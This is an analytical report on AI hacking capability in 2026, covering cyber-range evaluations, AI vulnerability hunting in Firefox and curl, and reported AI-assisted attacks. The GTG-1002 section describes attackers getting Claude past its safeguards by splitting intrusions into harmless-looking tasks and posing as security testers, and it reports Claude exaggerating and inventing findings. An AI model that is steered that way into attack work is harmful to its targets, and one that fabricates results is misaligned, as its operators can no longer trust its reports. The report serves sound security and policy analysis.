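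OpenAI's own experts got a different result on hardened targets. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours it had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the exploit to that release in another 12 hours. It also took over the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

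Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's set-up gave the model a lot of help, including source code, web access and many subagents. Two targets are also weak public evidence that the model can break "many" critical systems. But if OpenAI rated the model too high, that is a safer mistake than rating it too low, because a Critical rating obliges the company to add safeguards before release.

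The other leading models also seem to be getting better at hacking. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were the two models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

### Where AI makes an attack cheaper

None of these scores measures whether a model removes the obstacle that was holding attackers back. Practitioners care a good deal about that, and Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their framework around a very similar question. They argue that the main danger is that AI could drastically reduce the effort needed for work that used to take experts months, because that effort has kept the most complex attacks out of most people's reach.

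"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and uses them to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malicious software. It then identifies the bottlenecks in each and picks challenges that test the skills needed to get past them. The last step is to estimate how much a model lowers the cost of each stage of an attack.

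To check the bottlenecks, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate how many days an average Google specialist would need to repeat each stage of thirteen notorious attacks, including NotPetya, without AI. The team converted the days into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage of the attack | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
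|---|---|---|
| Preparing the exploit and malicious software | 36% | 9 |
| Studying the target | 19% | 7 |
| Carrying out the attack's goal | 18% | 5 |
| Triggering the exploit | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering it | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling the hacked machines remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing the malicious software | 3% | 2 |

If AI made the most expensive stage free, the average attack would still cost 64% of what it did before, so a group with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. If studying the target became free too, the group could afford about 2.2 times as many. That would be a real increase in danger, but modest compared with the jumps in test scores, which supports the practitioners' point that perfecting one step of an attack changes less than people expect.

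But the calculation assumes that attackers can buy skill. Removing one stage might make an attack possible for someone who could never have hired a Google specialist. The thirteen cases are also among the most damaging attacks on record. The gang that robbed the haulage company downloaded its exploit, so a model that writes exploits would have saved it almost nothing.

In 2025 Gemini did best at staying hidden (a 40% success rate) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and at a larger scale. Astra, by contrast, succeeded every time at Irregular's short exploitation tasks and about half the time at evasion. The two sets of challenges differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but AI has clearly become much better at the kind of work that cost attackers most in the Google survey. Irregular also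 estimated that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

### Planted flaws and known goals

Practitioners object that test designers usually plant a way in, while a real network isn't guaranteed to have one. AISI's experts build a range with a chain of flaws that leads from the first foothold to the end, so a model that keeps looking will eventually find something.

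This was a strong objection in the spring, but models no longer need planted flaws. Irregular's tests on real products had none, and Astra still solved 86 of them. Zero Energy had no planted way in either. There is also some evidence from live networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents that searched for weaknesses on a university network of 8,000 machines and outperformed nine of the ten human participants. AISI reported that its staff used several models to check a working copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real mistakes in two weeks. Planted flaws do make a test easier, as the drop from 100% to 38% in Irregular's results suggests.

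Testers also tell the model what to look for, and it can usually rely on the target being there. The haulage company's attackers didn't know where the backups were or which files were worth stealing. This would be harder to fix than planted flaws, because software can only score a test automatically if the goal is definite. OpenAI's experts came fairly close to fixing it by telling Astra to compromise a browser and leaving the rest to the model. But breaking into a browser doesn't require judging what a company would pay to get back.

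Test material that appeared in a model's training data can inflate scores in a similar way. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the test's old flaws were in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. So OpenAI built a version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after that data ended. Astra still far outperformed Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws.

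Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentCyberRange* that researchers have little access to open ranges with many machines where they could repeat such tests.

### Defenders and noise

Evaluators themselves consider the lack of defenders the most serious objection to their tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that tests must include active defenders rather than only passive targets. In April 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI attacker against simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with AI agents defending.

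Without defenders, the attacker took over every professional-grade range it attacked, but captured only 41% of the flags on a set of open-source networks. On two of those networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best defensive arrangement cut its captures from 100% of the flags to none. In a military intelligence exercise, defenders reduced the number of machines it captured from 16 to none. They were less successful in a simulated business, where the attacker took three times as long but still captured about six machines, compared with 11 without defenders.

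These results support the practitioners, with some reservations. Three authors work for the company that supplied the professional ranges. More importantly, few companies have defenders like these. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine and could secure them all at once. On the open-source networks, defenders running Claude Opus 4.6 finished their first round of fixes within 4 to 15 minutes, while the haulage company had left one fix waiting for five weeks. An attacker who fails against these defenders might still do very well against a company like that.

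How competently the defender responded to an attack also mattered a great deal. When a smaller model defended the simulated business, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had. But it never changed the stolen passwords and it locked itself out, so the attacker captured 11 machines, as many as with no defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to improve together, since both can use the same models. That may hold in a test range, where the testers install the defender, but real companies have to buy one and trust it with their machines.

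Most ranges also don't reward stealth, because a model can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords without consequence. Irregular's evasion tasks come closer to measuring how often a model would get caught, and Astra failed about half of them. That result is the best support in these tests for the practitioners' confidence in detection, but Irregular has only 22 short tasks, and evasion is one of three categories.

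The July break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test with real defenders. The models got in, and the company fought them off with considerable effort, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### What a pass or a fail proves

Evaluators reply that their tests can also make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. An attacker could write a better wrapper. Models also improve between releases, which is how Mythos Preview went from completing The Last Ones three times to six times in about a month.

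Safety researchers also point out that harder tests haven't stayed hard for long. Models began completing expert capture-the-flag tasks in 2025, The Last Ones in April 2026, Cooling Tower in May and Zero Energy by December. When practitioners dismissed results because a test lacked some difficulty, models often overcame that difficulty in the next round. This is a good reason not to rely on any particular obstacle lasting. It is weaker evidence about how models would perform against live defenders, because most of these tests became harder in ways other than adding defenders.

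A model that passes a test without cheating proves that an attack of that kind is possible under those conditions. AISI kept its conclusion about Mythos Preview suitably narrow, saying that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks by itself once it had access and instructions. The haulage company and a great many real businesses are weakly defended, though practitioners sometimes treat that condition as a reason to discount the result. The result doesn't carry over to a bank with a security team on duty all night, and it can't show whether any criminal will attempt such an attack.

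Passing one test also doesn't imply passing another. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones once. But according to The Decoder, it produced no complete exploits in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading American models produced 20. A model can apparently take over a poorly maintained network without being very good at writing exploits.

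A fail proves less than a pass, because it shows only that one version of a model, with one budget and one set of tools, did not succeed in the attempts it had. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, but results in May showed that it could attack industrial systems. A fail is more informative when the model had a large budget, the testers tried hard to help it and extra computing had stopped improving its results. The failures against AI defenders deserve the same caution, because they date from April, five months before Astra's release.

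## What happened when AI searched real software for flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software would use the model to repair their own systems first. They included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model.

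### How Anthropic ran the search

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program, its source code and a computer with no internet connection, and asked it to find a security flaw. The model first scored each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. Separate copies of the model then took a file each, starting with the highest scores. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong and ran the program to check. A last copy reviewed the reports and threw out those describing flaws too minor to matter.

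One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many video services rely on, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Both were impressive finds but of limited use to an attacker. The OpenBSD flaw can only crash a machine over the network, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit at all. A flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, was much more serious. With no human help after the first request, Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of the machine.

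Anthropic held the model back largely because it could write exploits like that one. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their biggest concern was its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. In one test, each model had 250 attempts at exploiting flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times, or 72.4%. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed those flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox. According to *Firefox 147* and *Section 3*, two pages of an online summary of the model's system card, the trials started from 50 kinds of crash, and nearly all the full successes used the same two bugs.

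Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders eventually, but thought attackers might gain first if companies released such models carelessly. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by April, so a public release would have helped other people find the unfixed ones. OpenAI was preparing to restrict a similar model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

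The secrecy also made Anthropic's claims hard to check. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of the withheld reports. These would later prove that Anthropic had the reports in April, but they couldn't establish the reports' quality.

### Firefox and curl

The strongest support for Anthropic came from Mozilla. Mythos Preview found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, some up to 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with a previous monthly record of 76. Opus 4.6 had found only 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox 148, according to the news report *Mozilla: Anthropic's Mythos found 271 zero-day vulnerabilities in Firefox 150*. In the same report, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance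 to win, decisively".

A few months earlier, maintainers mostly knew AI-written bug reports as "slop", according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The reports looked plausible and were easy to produce, but they took a long time to disprove. To address this, Mozilla's system had the model write and run a test case demonstrating each flaw it reported.

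Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that sceptics had noticed Mozilla's official notice for Firefox 150 credited Claude on just three CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. One entry can cover many bugs, so the counts of three and 271 can both be right, but the total of 271 doesn't show how serious the bugs were. Several of the bugs Mozilla described let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, but only after the attacker has used another flaw to take over the code inside it.

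The best-known result on the other side came from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Perhaps thirty billion copies are in use, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. In May someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent the project a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and one was an ordinary bug. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing", in a post that appears alongside his *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

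These results conflict less than they seem to, because other AI tools had already searched curl in the previous eight to ten months. Those searches led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the earliest tools had the easiest bugs to find. The curl result is therefore weak evidence about software that no AI has searched.

The curl scan is better evidence on whether Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier tools, and Stenberg saw no sign that it was. The Firefox results suggest that it was, since the same company's previous model had already searched Firefox and Mythos Preview still found about twelve times as many flaws. Some of that increase may have come from the way Mozilla ran the search. One scan of a small, unusually well-kept program can't outweigh the Firefox results, but it is a good reason not to expect a twelvefold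 increase everywhere.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argued that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same work. His company, AISLE, builds an AI system for finding flaws, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He gave eight small models the FreeBSD function that contained Anthropic's showcase flaw, told them what the function did and where its data came from, and asked them to assess it. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one of the eight fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

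The FreeBSD flaw is fairly obvious to anyone reading the right function. The code copies part of an incoming message into a space with 96 free bytes, but it accepts up to 400. The OpenBSD flaw requires a number to pass two seemingly contradictory checks, being below one value and above a higher one. It can pass both because network software numbers its data with counters that eventually wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other. If an attacker sends a number about two billion away from the expected range, the subtraction overflows and both comparisons come out true. The system then writes to an address that doesn't exist, and crashes.

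A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran six models three times on each version.

| Model | Flagged the flawed function | Passed the repaired function | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
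| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A- |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B- |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models flagged the flawed function every time, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18 runs. Such false alarms matter little if somebody has already picked out the right function, but they are a serious problem when a model has to search a whole program. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them seriously flawed, a model that flagged all ten and two thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,670 reports, only ten of them correct. The repaired FreeBSD function is an unusually hard case because it looks so much like the flawed one. But even if the model wrongly flagged only 5% of the sound functions, the ten correct reports would be mixed in with about 500 false ones.

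The cost of Anthropic's OpenBSD search shows the same difference. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known beforehand which run would succeed. It made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000, and these also produced several dozen other findings. Fort gave the models the right function at the start, so they avoided most of that work.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also noted that the models had been given context and hints. Fort had said that his experiment didn't show that small models could find and exploit the flaw on their own. AISLE's later *System Over Model* gave a better answer to the objection, reporting that a simple scanner running small models had detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The scanner also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

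AISLE's work is good evidence that finding flaws doesn't require Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence about exploits, which were a large part of Anthropic's reason for restricting the model. The FreeBSD exploit was too long to fit into one message, so Mythos Preview split it across several. When Fort asked his models to solve the same problem, they proposed other solutions, some plausible, but he didn't test any of them.

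AISLE's result could be cause for concern, though people often cite it as a reason to worry less. If cheap models that anyone can download are good at finding flaws, keeping one expensive model private protects defenders less than Anthropic hoped, and attackers may already have much of what they need.

### Practitioners' verdicts

Practitioners who had seen the model's work disagreed about it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Mozilla thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it hadn't found any entirely new kinds of flaw. Isaac Evans of the security company Semgrep called the model a real advance but the public response to it unsubstantiated, Reuters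 reported in May 2026.

Most of these people had a stake in the answer. Anthropic's partners were receiving an expensive product for free, and AISLE was competing with it. Stenberg had less to gain, and his view was more favourable to AI than the word "marketing" suggests. In the same post he wrote that AI tools were significantly better at finding flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects which hadn't used them would probably find a huge number of problems if they did. He was sceptical of one company's claim to be far ahead, but he agreed with safety researchers that the capability was real and already widespread.

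### One flaw, from report to repair

Curl's good result did not last. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that the curl team rated high severity, the first with that rating since October 2023. Tong had found it with OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for flaws, according to posts collected with Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg didn't know which model the service used, so the find could reflect a better model, a longer search or a different part of the code.

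The flaw affects programs that use curl to upload data to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. Curl frees the transfer's memory but keeps a pointer to it. When the program later shuts down its connections, curl can put data from the server into that memory and then use part of it to determine which code to run next. The server can then run its own code on the victim's machine.

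This kind of attack would be hard to carry out. The upload has to be about the right size, the computer's memory has to be laid out in a particular way, and the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg thought a crash was the most likely outcome, so the team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical.

The team confirmed the flaw within hours. It then had to write a fix, test it and work out how to release it without creating new problems. It shortened its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks, warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance, and released the fixed version on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The release came 29 days after the report, even though the team treated the flaw as urgent and the report was excellent.

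Even then, the release protected only those who installed it. A television that contains curl gets the fix only after the manufacturer builds an update and the television installs it, and some old devices will probably never get it. On the day of the release, the curl team also published a full explanation of the flaw and a working demonstration. Users need these details to judge how urgent an update is, but attackers can read them too.

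### The repair queue

Many practitioners say the limit on software security is fixing flaws, not finding them. Curl, for example, was receiving more than one security report a day by May, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Someone has to check each claim, judge its severity, write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and explain it to the public. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working time on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

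Most of the reports were now accurate and detailed rather than slop. They were also much too long, but maintainers couldn't responsibly ignore them. In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Nothing came up that required an emergency response, although Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. Paying customers still got support during the pause, which might have prompted worried companies to sign up, but none did.

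Anthropic's figures show a similar queue across open-source software. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gave these totals for 22 May, after the company had searched more than 1,000 projects.

| Flaws rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws, whatever their severity | 1,587 |
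| Real, with the high or critical rating confirmed | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws already fixed.

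Totals of "high-severity" flaws also call for some caution. In April, human reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of the severity ratings in a sample of 198 reports. By May, they had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 1,094 of the 1,587 real flaws, or 69%. Anthropic's partners had reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software, but outsiders have no comparable way to check that number.

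Outside scorers can also disagree with the people who wrote the code about how severe a flaw is. By late October, the automated tracker stack.watch listed 69 published curl vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with nine for all of 2025. It gave the 2026 vulnerabilities an average severity of 7.63 out of 10. By mid-October, the curl team had rated only one of the year's vulnerabilities high.

In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low in severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report got the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Because 41 of the reports identified something worth fixing, they still made a lot of work for the team, and eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote about them. He was considering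 leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

Curl had already changed its rules to cope. From 26 October it asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg accepted that this would give attackers slightly more time to exploit them. That risk may have grown. Epoch AI reported that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had both described Mythos Preview combining low-severity bugs into a serious exploit, and a maintainer who judges each bug separately could miss such a combination.

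Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue. In June it added about 150 organisations to the programme, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, described in its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The money could pay for more maintainers, but they would need time to learn the code. Giving more organisations a powerful search tool will also produce more reports.

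### Attackers don't have to wait

Both communities broadly agree that fixing flaws is the bottleneck, and Anthropic says so too. To a practitioner, a long queue of unfixed flaws means that attackers already had more than they needed, so finding thousands more may not change much. A safety researcher is likely to conclude nearly the opposite, because defenders have to deal with every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. A false report also takes up a maintainer's afternoon, whereas an attacker can test it by running the exploit, which uses some computing time.

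A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the patch a "roadmap to the bug". An N-day is a flaw that has become public but that many users haven't yet fixed.

To test how well Mythos Preview could exploit known flaws, Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 found in Linux in 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those succeeded. One fairly complex exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while such work had typically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. However, these exploits only give more power to someone who already has an account on the machine, and the two that Anthropic published need a setting that most well-secured machines turn off.

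The FreeBSD flaw is a real example. FreeBSD published its notice about the flaw on 26 March, as AISLE noted. By 7 April, an outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, could exploit it with some human guidance. Stenberg described defenders doing something similar. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers feed them to AI models to look for related mistakes, and attackers can do the same.

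To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker used to need two weeks to turn a fix into an exploit and now needs one day. The haulage company, which left its fix waiting for five weeks, would have been exposed for three weeks before and is now exposed for nearly five. A more careful company that installs fixes after ten days used to be safe and is now exposed for nine days. The biggest change is therefore for organisations that were reasonably careful by the old standards. That helps explain why the NCSC now advises installing fixes within hours, though few organisations with two administrators could manage it.

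Anthropic's own results give some support to the practitioners' point that software has protections besides installing fixes. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the core of Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them from outside, because Linux has several layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues distinguished between defences that block an attack outright and those that merely make it tedious. They expect the second kind to become much weaker, since a model can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. If they are right, the friction argument will be stronger for obstacles like detection than for those that rely on an attacker running out of patience.

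## Reports of real attacks that used AI

A model's ability to keep doing tedious work helps attackers only if they can get it to work for them. In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that spies had done this with a product anyone could buy. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described break-ins that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Security practitioners immediately began arguing about how much of the account to believe.

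### The GTG-1002 campaign

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through software they had built. The software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences.

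Once an operator had entered a target, Claude studied the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, allow Claude to use the passwords it had collected, and decide which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

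Anthropic inferred that figure from the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them. At its busiest the group made several requests per second, which is good evidence that nobody was directing each step but doesn't clearly support a particular percentage. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share in these examples was roughly 3 to 5%, well below the 10 to 20% Anthropic estimated for the whole campaign.

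Neither figure seems to include the work of building the software. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the operation.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

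### What practitioners objected to

Some readers were terrified. Senator Chris Murphy wrote that "this is going to destroy us", according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). But many practitioners thought they were reading an advertisement.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so companies couldn't search their systems for signs of the group. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. Anthropic largely agreed about the techniques, saying that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools and put its own programming work into connecting them.

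Anthropic could have published more. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that the security company Volexity had published indicators and details of methods a month earlier, in its report on another suspected Chinese group that used language models. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research laboratories. That probably helped some defenders, but nobody else could check the account.

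According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that models would give the attackers 90% of what they wanted while everybody else had to put up with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations. But Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how often it succeeded. A model can do 90% of the work in a campaign that mostly fails, as this one did. If the "handful" of successful intrusions means five, then 25 of the 30 targets kept the group out. That result is compatible with Tentler's experience of unreliable models.

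Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made an objection that is harder to answer. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks, but said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, which ones the group could have done with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene. She was asking about uplift. The 80 to 90% figure doesn't measure that, because a gang that leaves an ordinary scanning program running overnight also gives most of the work to a machine.

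Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American product whose maker was likely to catch them, and wondered whether they had wanted the publicity. Klein pointed to overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and to a list of targets that would suit China's security ministry. The question of motive matters much more for deciding who was responsible than for establishing what Claude did.

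### Familiar methods at a lower price

People who defend Anthropic can accept that every technique was old. Klein thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. He also said it still needed a human operator, which was why Anthropic hadn't called it fully automatic. If one operator with Claude can replace ten people, security teams will recognise every technique but have far more attacks to deal with.

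Cheaper attacks can also change who is worth attacking. In an invented example, breaking into a small company costs a gang $10,000 in skilled labour and brings in $5,000 on average, so the gang leaves such companies alone, however weak their security. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, attacking them becomes profitable, even without a new exploit. Much of small companies' protection may have come from being unprofitable to attack.

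Forrester, a research and advisory company, made a similar argument in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. It thought attackers were adding AI to methods that already worked, which let them attack faster and on a larger scale. It also thought the security industry paid too much attention to novel attacks, since attackers rarely need them. Many practitioners agree, so it is inconsistent for them to dismiss an AI attack for using familiar methods.

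AI companies can also read the instructions that attackers give their models. Defenders normally see only the results, such as a login, a scan and a copied database, and usually can't tell whether a person or a model was behind them. Forrester noted that nobody else can see these instructions, so without the companies' reports the public would know very little about how attackers use AI.

Anthropic acknowledged, however, that it could see only how Claude was used. It learns little about what happened inside a victim's network except through Claude, and it can no longer observe an attacker who switches to a model on a private computer. A full account of an attack would need both the victim's records and the attacker's prompts.

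### Who gains from the reports

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. He accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta also had a stake in the argument, because it had released powerful open-weight models.

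Practitioners had some reason to be suspicious. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix in Clinton's example, and Clinton backed down. By 2026, however, Anthropic's models were finding serious flaws, as Mozilla's results showed. Clinton's mistaken claim justified asking for evidence two years later, but not assuming there would be none.

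Security companies profit from alarm more directly, because frightened organisations buy protection. After the attacks of autumn 2026, Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, told The Washington Post that energy and water companies needed to be "immediately and comprehensively" tested, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). He may well be right, but Horizon3 sells automated security testing, so a sceptic can discount his advice as easily as a practitioner can discount Anthropic's.

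This mutual discounting matters because several independent bodies seldom confirm the same attack. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. For 201 of these, all the public evidence comes from a single independent publisher, and only 57 have evidence from two or more. The database's top grade, "confirmed", requires a statement from the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts. GTG-1002 would meet that definition on Anthropic's word alone, so the grade is little help to somebody who doesn't trust Anthropic.

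A company's statement is more credible when it makes the company look bad. Anthropic's statement that Claude invented findings is fairly credible for that reason. Its statement that spies used Claude to get into government agencies is harder to judge, because it is both embarrassing and flattering to the company.

### The zero-day that Google reported

On 11 May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminals were planning together to use it against many targets at once. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source program for administering computers through a web page. It let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but only with a valid username and password.

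Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, without seeing the prompts. The code had long explanatory comments, an invented severity score and the tidy layout of a textbook example. Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it didn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

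The type of flaw also gives some support to Google's view. The program's developer had written in an exception that trusted something it shouldn't have. Traditional scanning tools mostly look for crashes and badly handled input, but this code ran without any visible fault. Google argued that language models are good at spotting such flaws because they can infer what a developer intended and notice code that contradicts it. A careful human reader can do that too, so a group with enough skill and time could almost certainly have carried out the attack without AI.

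The criminals may never have used the exploit successfully. Google said that its discovery may have prevented them from doing so, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' mistakes had probably interfered with its use. Practitioners see such setbacks as a normal part of an attack, but a safety researcher is more likely to notice that criminals had a zero-day apparently made with AI only five weeks after Anthropic withheld a model for fear of such uses.

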